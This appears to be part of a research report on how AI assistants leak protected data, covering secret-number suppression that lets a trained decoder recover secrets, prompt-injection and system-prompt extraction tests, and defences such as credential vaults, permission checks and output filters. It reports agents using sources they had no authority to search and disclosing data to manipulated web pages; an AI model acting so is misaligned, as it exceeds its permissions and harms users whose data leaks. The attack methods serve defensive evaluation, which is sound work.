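Suppression is 1 if a model never produces the secret and 0 if it produces the secret as often as expected by chance, which is one in 100 two-digit numbers for a two-digit secret. Opus 4.6 had a suppression of 0.63, so the secret made up about 0.37 percent of the two-digit numbers it produced (1 − 0.0037/0.01 = 0.63).

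An idealised example shows how avoidance can reveal a secret. Suppose a model's secret is 42. It never writes 42 and draws the other 99 two-digit values, from 00 to 99, evenly and independently. The chance that a particular other value is still missing after *n* numbers is (98/99)ⁿ, so the expected count of other missing values is 99 × (98/99)ⁿ:

| Numbers produced | Other values expected to be missing |
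|---|---|
| 100 | 36 |
| 300 | 4.7 |
| 500 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 |

After the model has generated 50 lists of 20 numbers, 42 will almost certainly be the only value it has not used. Anyone who counts the values can then work out the secret, even though the model has followed its instruction perfectly.

Looking for missing values becomes impractical for longer secrets. With four digits, an observer would need about 147,000 numbers to reach the same certainty. The method that recovered 82 percent of four-digit secrets used about 100 numbers for each digit, far too few to show which of 10,000 values is missing. The models must therefore also distort broader patterns, such as how often their numbers begin with a particular digit.

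Real models don't draw numbers evenly, even without a secret. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that models trained further after pre-training choose 7 too often, and *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025) found that models avoid certain values altogether. A missing 42 is therefore weak evidence that 42 is the secret, unless the observer knows how often the same model writes 42 when the secret is a different number. The decoder learns this from the answers collected in the first step.

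Avoiding a word can reveal it in the same way. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them to avoid anything associated with it, and asked for a short story. Claude Sonnet 4.6 set at least 10 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, including those for "violin" and "copper". When the secret word was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. A reader with all 15 stories could work out that secret by elimination.

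### Evidence for the suppression explanation

If suppression causes the leak, an observer should be able to recover the protected number but not other numbers in the same context. The researchers tested this by adding several unprotected numbers. The decoder recovered those at about the rate of chance on every model, while it recovered the protected number far more often on four of the six models tested:

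| Model | Number introduced as a secret code, few other numbers | Number on one line of a memory file, long text with other numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 53.9% | 60.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.8% | 1.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.8% | 0.3% |

These rates are for whole two-digit numbers, which a random guess would get right 1 percent of the time. They varied a lot with the choice of test numbers, but the contrast with the unprotected numbers is strong evidence that the leak depends on protection. The table also shows that a realistic context can nearly stop the leak. On three of the four models, recovery fell to about 3 percent or less when the secret was one line among other personal details.

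Models that suppress more should also leak more. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between suppression and leakage was 0.95, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the models in the same order. Most of this correlation comes from the gap between models that leak and models that don't. Among the three models the researchers class as leaky for this comparison, the correlation was 0.50, which is uninformative with so few models. GPT-5.4 suppressed its secret more than Opus 4.6 did (0.69 against 0.63) but leaked less. Suppression therefore helps predict whether a model leaks, but not how much it leaks.

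The researchers also compared four training stages of an open model, OLMo-3-32B-Think. They measured the observer's remaining uncertainty about a two-digit secret in bits, where 6.64 bits means that all 100 values are still equally likely. Uncertainty fell from 2.91 bits after pre-training to 1.37 bits at the end of training. Leakage increased during fine-tuning on example answers and during the final stage of reinforcement learning, but changed little during the stage between them, which trained the model on preferred answers. The model already leaked a great deal after pre-training, so later training can't be the only cause. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

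### Emphatic confidentiality instructions

A stronger instruction to keep a number secret made it easier to recover on some models. The researchers trained each decoder on answers produced under a standard instruction, then used it on answers produced under others. The table shows the share of individual digits it recovered from two-digit secrets, where chance is 10 percent:

| Model | Long formal policy | Standard instruction | One short line | Note in a memory file |
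|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64% | 43% | 5% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62% | 42% | 17% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68% | 70% | 69% | 66% |

The formal policy forbade the model to output the number, paraphrase it, encode it or confirm a guess. This policy produced the most leakage on Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while the casual wordings there produced very little suppression and almost no leakage. Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided the number almost completely under every wording, so emphasis made no clear difference.

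This experiment used only ten test numbers per model, and the instructions differed in length and layout as well as in how forceful they were. The researchers did not retrain the decoders, so part of the fall under the casual wordings could be due to the answers being unfamiliar to the decoders. Unfamiliarity can't explain the rise under the formal policy, which was just as new to them.

A study of a smaller open model, Qwen3-8B, found the opposite effect. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, asked an observer to tell from one list of random numbers which of four PINs the model held, or whether it held none. Chance is 20 percent. The table shows how the results changed with the instruction:

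| Instruction to the model | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Do not reveal the password | 79.2% |
| Do not let the password affect the numbers | 60.0% |
| Act as if there were no password | 50.4% |
| Expect an audit for leaks | 44.0% |

These instructions address the hidden influence of the password, whereas the formal policy mainly forbids the model to disclose the number in any form. The conflicting results could be due to that difference or to differences in the models and methods, and neither study tested the other's wordings. A developer can't know whether a more forceful instruction will reduce or increase this kind of leak without testing the specific model.

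The observer in this study needed the model's weights. For each candidate PIN, the researchers put that PIN in the model's instructions and calculated how probable the observed list was. They guessed the candidate that made the list most probable. With about 20 lists per PIN, they identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly, each from 10,000 possibilities, although they had removed every list that contained the PIN or a close copy of it. When they asked for numbers from 1 to 10, the lists were nearly identical whatever the PIN, and the observer did no better than chance.

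In Holtzman and West's stories, a stronger instruction to hide the secret word had mixed effects. When seven models were told not to reveal or hint at the word, a second model could name it exactly from their stories in 45 of 210 trials. When they were also told to avoid all associations with it, the second model named it in only 2 of 210. But avoiding the word's associations still leaked information about it. The second model was also shown two stories, one written when that word was the secret and one when another word was, and had to pick the first. For Opus 4.6, it was right only 25 percent of the time, so a reader who always chose the story it rejected would have been right 75 percent of the time. Short jokes revealed nothing about the secret, because models mostly told the same few jokes whatever it was.

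### Traces in everyday requests and personal memories

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* also used 178 requests from real conversations with chatbots, because people don't usually ask assistants for random numbers. Each model had a single digit to protect. The decoders used features such as the length and style of an answer, and some worked from answers with every digit removed. One of those identified Opus 4.6's secret digit in 61.3 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent by chance. All six models in this test leaked more than chance would explain. An evaluator who only searches the text for the protected value would find nothing in the answers with digits removed.

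The same work tested health, financial and other memories, using one invented user from the CIMemories benchmark. Opus 4.6 received a random selection of 15 facts about the user and wrote ordinary messages. A decoder then judged from each message whether a particular fact had been in the context:

| Method | Present facts correctly detected | Absent facts wrongly reported as present |
|---|---|---|
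| Trained decoder | 63.8% | 31.9% |
| Ordinary judge model that looks for stated facts | 8.2% | 2.4% |

The decoder made far more false reports than the judge, so for a fair comparison it was adjusted to match the judge's false-report rate of 2.4 percent. At that rate, it detected 14.0 percent of the facts that were present, compared with 8.2 percent for the judge. In one example, the user had read two books about adoption. The model's email about productivity at work did not mention the books, but the decoder detected that the fact was in the context.

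The result is modest because the decoder, at its normal setting, wrongly flagged nearly a third of the absent facts as present, so a single guess about someone's health would be unreliable. The decoder also detected only whether a known fact was present, and the researchers give no separate rates for health and finance. Suppression probably doesn't explain the result, since it depends on an instruction to protect a particular value. The memories may instead have influenced which details the model included and how it wrote.

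### Limits of the evidence

The strongest results are for short random numbers, and the observer has to know their length. Many people use dates as PINs, so real PINs are less random, which could make them easier or harder to recover. No experiment recovered a whole eight-digit number from ordinary answers, so there is no evidence that such answers reveal a complete card number or a long password. However, injected instructions did get agents to reveal full Social Security numbers that they refused to give when asked directly.

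The observer also has to know which model an assistant uses and pay to train a decoder for it. At August 2026 prices, collecting the training answers for two-digit secrets on Opus 4.6 took 4,000 requests and cost about $54. Collecting them for the digit-by-digit attack on four-digit secrets took 200,000 requests and cost about $5,000. The observer sends these requests to the public model, not to the victim's assistant, and can use one decoder against every user of that model. The victim's assistant would receive relatively few requests, and none would look like an attempt to steal anything.

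### What this means for data singled out for protection

Developers are more likely to write a special instruction for a PIN than for a hotel preference. That instruction may stop the model from stating the PIN but also give an observer a pattern to look for. In the test with several numbers, only the protected number had this weakness. The others were not safer overall, because the model had no instruction to withhold them if someone asked.

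The risk also depends on how many values an item could have, not only on its sensitivity. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values and a nine-digit identity number has up to a billion, but a test result for an infection may have only two. If a model has instructions to hide that result, an observer only has to tell two possibilities apart, so a very faint trace might be enough. Nobody has tested this for diagnoses, but it is a reason to doubt that health data is safe just because long numbers are hard to recover.

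Evaluators can look for such traces by changing the protected value and nothing else. For example, a clinic could have its assistant write 100 routine appointment letters in random order, half with a positive test result in the context and half with a negative one. A reader who hasn't seen the contexts would guess the result behind each letter. Random guessing would get 60 or more right only about 3 percent of the time, so a score that high would suggest a leak. A score near 50 would be weaker evidence of safety, because a trained decoder can find patterns that a reader misses.

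The evaluator should run the same comparison on refusals. *PromptKeeper* (2024), a study of how to protect a model's hidden instructions, warns that refusals can guide an attacker's search if the model refuses only when an answer would have leaked something. If the clinic's assistant answers questions about patients with a negative result but declines to discuss those with a positive one, each refusal reveals that the patient tested positive.

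## Choosing protections for each class of data

A refusal can reveal that the model has sensitive information, and an instruction to protect a number can leave traces of the number in other answers. Neither problem arises if the model never receives the data. Designers should therefore decide what data to include in an assistant's context before they decide which tools it may use, which messages to block and how to train the model.

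### Keeping credentials out of the context

An assistant can use a password without reading it. The user's passwords stay in a vault that the model can't open. To log in to a shop, the model sends a request to a trusted program called a broker, which takes the password from the vault, gives it to the shop and returns only the result. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype that also checks each request against a policy and keeps a record that is hard to alter unnoticed. The paper sets out a plan for evaluating the prototype, so the case for the design relies more on reasoning than on measurement.

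A vault protects a password but not everything the password gives access to. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) divides the exposure of a credential into five stages. A vault eliminates the first two, because a credential that never enters the context can't spread from there to logs and other copies. It doesn't prevent the last two, because an agent without the credential can still carry out harmful actions that the broker is authorised to perform. A hidden instruction might cause a payment without obtaining the bank password, so the broker also needs limits on what it will do.

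Credentials can also get back into the model's context. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 skills (add-on packages for agents) from a public marketplace. Debug logging accounted for 73.5 percent of the vulnerabilities they found. Programmers often print a program's values while looking for bugs, and agent frameworks copy this output into the context. A vault therefore keeps a password out of the context only if no tool that receives the password prints it.

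### Limiting what tools return

Assistants need to read most other personal data at some point, but they seldom need the whole record. A limited query returns only the answer the task requires. If an assistant checks whether its user is free at ten, the calendar tool can return "busy until eleven" and leave out the reason. This would prevent many leaks in which private details accompany necessary facts, a common kind of leak in Gupta and colleagues' tests.

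The difficulty is deciding what data a task requires. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a request in ordinary language doesn't specify the data it needs, and that designers have to set tools' permissions before they know exactly what data the tools will handle. One earlier design, AirGapAgent, uses a separate model to select the necessary data before the assistant deals with an outsider.

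*MINIM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to agents that work from the contents of a screen. Software on the user's device scores each element of the screen for sensitivity and for how necessary it is to the task, then removes unneeded elements before anything goes to the model's server. In training, mistakes about necessity count for more when the element is sensitive. The method reduced leaks of sensitive, irrelevant content in tests on realistic web pages, but it would give a booking with a low sensitivity score less protection than a login code.

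Telling an agent to use only the data it needs is a weaker protection than removing its access to the rest. In *GapLeak*, such instructions only partly reduced disclosure and made agents complete fewer tasks. The main cause of disclosure was that agents lacked information they needed to finish a task. They then searched sources they had no authority to use, and disclosed what they had collected when manipulated web pages prompted them to.

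### Checking permissions before retrieval

A permission check can keep a stored memory out of the context without any assessment of how sensitive the memory is. In *Authorization Before Context* (Liu, 2026), each memory has a list of the people who were present when the assistant recorded it. The software adds the memory to a new context only if everyone who will see the new conversation is on that list.

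Suppose Ana tells her assistant about an illness in a private conversation. The assistant can't use this memory in a group chat with Ben, because Ben wasn't part of that conversation. But it can mention something from the group chat when writing to Ben alone later. If the software can't tell who is present, it uses only public memories.

In 79 synthetic scenarios, no forbidden fact entered the context. The rule guarantees this result as long as the software identifies the participants correctly, so the test mainly shows that the software implements the rule correctly. The rule protects preferences as strictly as diagnoses, which is useful because models tend to protect preferences poorly.

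The rule also blocks people who are entitled to the information. If Ana wants her assistant to tell a new doctor about her illness, the rule prevents it because the doctor wasn't in the original audience. Liu accepts such errors because software that tried to infer who else should know could introduce new leaks. An assistant that uses this rule therefore needs to let Ana approve a particular disclosure.

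### What the banking defences cost

When private data does enter the context, designers can limit the tools through which it might leave. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this and three other defences on GPT-4o, using their original four injected requests:

- Tool filtering restricts the agent to the tools it needs for the customer's task.
- An injection detector scans what the tools return and stops the run if it finds an attack.
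- Prompt repetition gives the agent the customer's request again after each tool call.
- Delimiters mark the text that tools return, with an instruction to ignore commands inside the marks.

The table shows how often the agent completed ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking it, and how often attacks succeeded:

| Defence | Task success, 16 tasks | Attack success, 16 tasks | Task success, 48 tasks | Attack success, 48 tasks |
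|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 7.8% | 81.2% | 11.4% |
| Tool filtering | 50.0% | 3.1% | 83.3% | 1.0% |
| Injection detector | 43.8% | 0% | 47.9% | 1.5% |
| Prompt repetition | 25.0% | 0% | 79.1% | 7.3% |
| Delimiters | 78.8% | 7.0% | 73.1% | 10.3% |

The smaller test is weak evidence that either protection works. Tool filtering reduced successful attacks from five in 64 runs to two, which could easily be chance. No attacks succeeded with the detector, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. In the larger test, successful attacks fell from about 22 in 192 runs to two with tool filtering and three with the detector, which is much stronger evidence that both work.

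Tool filtering did not measurably reduce the share of tasks completed in the larger test, where the difference between 81.2 and 83.3 percent amounts to one task. The detector reduced it substantially in both tests. Those runs contained no attacks, so the detector must have stopped many of them because of harmless text.

The results for prompt repetition suggest that the two tests differed in more than the number of tasks. The agent completed only four of the original 16 tasks with this defence. Even if it had completed all 32 new tasks, its total would have been 36 of 48, or 75 percent, but the reported figure is 79.1 percent. The agent probably did better on the original tasks the second time, so the large drops in task completion in the smaller test may not be typical.

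Tool filtering probably worked well because the attacker needed the email tool, which few of the banking tasks use. An assistant that regularly answers email needs that tool. Its designers could restrict recipients instead, for example by requiring approval before it writes to an address that the user has never contacted.

Another protection is to restrict where each class of data may go. *Agents That Know Too Much* describes a long-established method in which every value carries a label, anything made from that value inherits the label, and a policy limits where labelled data can travel. For example, a home address labelled for deliveries could go to a courier but not to a newsletter. The method is harder to apply to text from a language model, because software can't easily tell which parts of the context influenced a sentence. A cautious system would give the whole message every label in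 the context, and so block many harmless messages.

The banking results combine all four requests, so they don't show whether any defence protected passwords better than addresses.

### Filtering messages before they leave

An output filter is ordinary software outside the model, so an attacker can't use prompts to override its rules. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested one on a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The chatbot's standing instructions contained three secrets, and a second model tried to extract them by sending ten messages in each round and using the replies to improve the next ten. A score of at least 0.9 out of 1 counted as a critical leak, which generally meant that the chatbot had revealed all three secrets.

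| Defence | Round of first critical leak |
|---|---|
| Screening incoming messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the instructions | 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's message | 84 |
| Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's | 247 |
| Security rules at both ends of the instructions | 277 |
| Output filter | None in 500 |

The researchers repeated the 500-round test three times with the filter alone and three times with all the defences together, and recorded no leaks. They report a total of 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 would make 30,000.

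This result is weaker evidence than it appears. The filter blocked any reply that contained text from the instructions, and the scoring also searched for exact text, so a secret that the model had encoded or spelled out in words could have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. Several of the researchers also work for Swept AI, which sells tools for checking such defences.

In one of the researchers' tests, with every defence except the output filter in place, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something. None scored above 0.10, and a single secret would have scored 0.30, so only fragments of the instructions leaked. Defences that failed separately protected all three secrets when combined, at least for 500 rounds. This complicates the researchers' conclusion that security can't depend on the model.

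Checking information before it is sent can also work for agents on websites. In *GapLeak*, a check just before the agent submitted information prevented most unauthorised disclosure without further reducing task success.

### Which data detectors recognise

Deep and colleagues' filter knew exactly which text to look for. An assistant can do the same with its user's own password or address. For other people's data, a filter has to recognise personal information by its type, and detectors differ greatly in the types they cover. The table compares a detector by Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, who work at Cisco, with the categories that OpenAI (2026) lists for its Privacy Filter:

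| Type of data | Cisco detector | OpenAI Privacy Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Card, passport and Social Security numbers | Yes | Yes |
| Phone number | Yes | Yes |
| Password | No | Yes |
| Home address | No | Yes |
| Medical condition | No | No |
| Personal preference | No | No |
| Booking | No | Only parts, such as the guest's name |

Hsu and Berlin's detector also needs some sign of what a number is. It should not flag "YV9022888" as a passport number in a sentence that only asks somebody to bring it. This avoids false alarms but can let unlabelled numbers through. Privacy Filter, by contrast, can mask information that isn't private, such as the date of a product launch in an example from OpenAI's announcement.

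Older filters that rely mainly on patterns cover even less. *SurrogateShield* (2026) compared its detector with Microsoft's widely used Presidio on 1,124 requests. These contained 197 addresses and 32 access keys, and Presidio could not detect either type.

Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *REDACT*, measured detection by sensitivity, using 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Their high-sensitivity group includes health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth. Passwords, card numbers and home addresses are in the medium group. The table shows recall, the share of items that each detector found, for the high-sensitivity group:

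| Detector | Recall |
|---|---|
| Presidio | 7% |
| GLiNER | 42% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% |

Presidio found 23 percent of the items in the low-sensitivity group, which includes cities and job titles. The other four detectors did best on the high-sensitivity group. Privacy Filter's result is misleading, though, because much of it came from broad labels for numbers and accounts, and it still had difficulty with categories such as religion. The synthetic text may also have helped the language models, because it can state an illness more plainly than a real email would.

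A detector's overall score depends heavily on which types of data the test includes. OpenAI reports an F1 score of 96 percent for Privacy Filter on one benchmark, excluding the categories that the filter doesn't cover. F1 combines recall with the share of a detector's flags that are correct. When Vats and colleagues tested the filter on 51 types, its F1 score was 51 percent. In *PIIBench* (2026), which has 48 types, no detector reached 14 percent, and the best one found no examples of most types.

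Pattern filters therefore cover mostly the labelled numbers that models already leak least. They are still useful, since the agents in AgentCIScope sometimes leaked those numbers. But they do almost nothing to protect preferences, bookings and diagnoses. A language model can detect many diagnoses, but it also has to judge whether the recipient should have them. OpenAI recommends keeping human review in medical, legal and financial work.

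### Training models to judge the setting

Developers can train a model to decide which facts suit a task. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a method called CI-RL. The prompt tells the model to reason about contextual integrity before it answers, and reinforcement learning then rewards good disclosures. *It Takes Two* (2026) gives the reward as

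reward = (needed facts included ÷ all needed facts) − (forbidden facts included ÷ all forbidden facts).

A message with four of five needed facts and one of four forbidden ones scores 0.8 − 0.25 = 0.55. A message that includes every fact or none scores zero, so the model can't succeed by always sharing or always withholding. But the model receives only a single score, which doesn't identify which facts it wrongly shared or withheld.

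*It Takes Two* introduces SELFCI, a method that gives more detailed feedback. The model first explains why each fact in a training example should or should not be shared. Two versions of the same model then act as teachers, one with the reasons for sharing in its context and the other with the reasons for withholding. Training moves the model towards words to which both teachers assign high probability.

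When the two teachers have equal weight, the target probability of each next word is proportional to √(*p*₁ × *p*₂), where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the teachers' probabilities. If one teacher gives a word a probability of 0.4 and the other gives it 0.001, the square root is 0.02. If both give a word 0.2, it is 0.2. A word that is likely under only one teacher therefore gets a lower target probability than a word that is moderately likely under both.

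These are the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model:

| Measure | Before training | CI-RL | SELFCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld forbidden facts | 58.1% | 69.0% | 85.2% |
| Included needed facts | 65.8% | 63.0% | 64.1% |
| Did both | 36.2% | 45.2% | 55.3% |
| CIMemories violation rate after 48 tasks | About 26% | About 21% | Under 5% |
| Leakage rate in PrivacyLens agent scenarios | 56.6% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

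SELFCI greatly reduced leaks from accumulated memories, and in the method's main test the model remained nearly as useful as before. The improvement was much smaller in the agent scenarios, where the model still leaked information almost half the time. SELFCI also did worse than CI-RL on a version of DeepSeek-R1, withholding forbidden facts in 71.5 percent of answers, compared with 79.5 percent for CI-RL.

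The researchers trained only small models, used synthetic data, and scored only final answers. They did not test the models against adversarial instructions. The figures combine all kinds of facts, so they can't show whether diagnoses gained as much protection as preferences. Companies that buy access to a commercial model usually can't apply this training themselves.

### Governing stored memories

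A company can instead place a check between a model and its memories, without changing the model. Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HEAMS* with MilaMem, a memory system they built. Under their recall policy, a language model examines each memory that a search returns and passes sensitive information to the assistant only if the task clearly needs it. The assistant then writes a message to someone else.

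| Measure, over 729 tasks | No memory | MilaMem | MilaMem with recall policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden details leaked | 1.20% | 35.32% | 16.67% |
| Tasks with a leak | 2.88% | 57.61% | 31.82% |
| Permitted details included | 26.45% | 63.13% | 57.49% |
| Helpful answers | 33.88% | 74.90% | 70.10% |
| Helpful answers without a leak | 33.20% | 30.86% | 45.95% |

The policy cut the leakage of forbidden details by more than half, but it also turned a net 4.8 percent of tasks from a helpful answer to an unhelpful one. Without the policy, MilaMem produced fewer helpful, leak-free answers than an assistant with no memory, as did the four other memory systems in the test.

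Information still leaked in nearly a third of the tasks. The policy also applies only to information that the checking model classifies as sensitive, so it may let preferences through. It accepts or rejects whole memories, so if one memory contains both the time of an appointment and the diagnosis behind it, the assistant gets both or neither. Language models scored the answers, and the researchers did not compare those scores with human judgements.

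Users can also set a retention policy, such as a rule against storing health information. Goel and colleagues tested 12 such rules, each covering one category. With the rules in place, MilaMem could later recall at most 15.63 percent of prohibited facts, down from as much as 100 percent, but its recall of permitted facts also fell, from 100 to 84.47 percent. Deleting facts later was less reliable. MilaMem carried out 47 percent of deletion requests, and no other system carried out more than 19 percent. It is therefore safer not to store a diagnosis that an assistant will never need.

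### A password, a home address and a medical condition in one assistant

Suppose a woman with diabetes has an assistant that reads her email and calendar, shops online and remembers what she tells it. She asks it to reorder her insulin from an online pharmacy, then to email her manager to move a meeting that clashes with a clinic appointment. The pharmacy needs her password for the login page, her address for the courier and her condition for the pharmacist. Her manager needs only the new meeting time.

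| Item | Protection | Cost | Result that would show failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | A vault, with a broker that logs in only at the pharmacy's registered web address | Setting up each service; no automatic logins on new sites | The password appears in the context or a log, or the broker logs in to a fake site |
| Home address | Software that adds the address to approved delivery forms, and a filter that looks for it in other messages | More approvals; some proper messages blocked | The address reaches the manager or the pharmacy's marketing staff, or the courier doesn't get it |
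| Medical condition | A calendar tool that returns only times, a permission check on memories, and the user's approval for each new recipient | More approvals; less helpful messages | The manager can work out the condition, or the pharmacist doesn't receive it |

To test the vault, an evaluator can store an invented password, run both tasks with and without injected instructions, and search every context, tool result and log for the password in plain or encoded form. If it appears even once, the design has failed, because the model should never receive the password. The evaluator should also send the assistant to a copy of the pharmacy's site at another address. If the woman wants to see her password, the vault can show it to her directly. The broker still needs a spending limit, since an attacker might get the assistant to place an order without learning the password.

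The address needs a different protection because several people may properly receive it. The model can write "home address" in an order, and software can fill in the real one after checking the recipient. The filter should recognise variants such as "St" and "Street", but it won't catch a description such as "the house opposite the station". The software should first ask a buyer like the one in the Muse incident to approve the visit. An evaluator can test the filter with matched pairs of requests, one from the courier and one from the marketing staff. A filter that blocks both would leak no addresses, but it would also prevent the courier from delivering the insulin.

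The medical condition is the hardest item to protect, because an email can reveal it by mentioning insulin or naming a clinic. The most reliable protection is to keep these details out of the assistant's context when it writes to her manager. Liu's rule would do this for her memories, but it would also withhold the condition from the pharmacist, so she would have to approve that disclosure. To avoid the careless approvals that Meta's executives feared with Muse, the assistant could ask once for each new recipient and purpose, and remember her answer for later orders.

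An evaluator could have the assistant write at least 73 varied emails to people outside healthcare, with the sender's health condition recorded in different ways, and ask readers what they can infer about the sender's health. No leaks in 73 emails would suggest a leak rate below 5 percent. The evaluator should also run the same number of tasks in which a pharmacist or doctor needs to know the condition, and count how often the assistant leaves it out.
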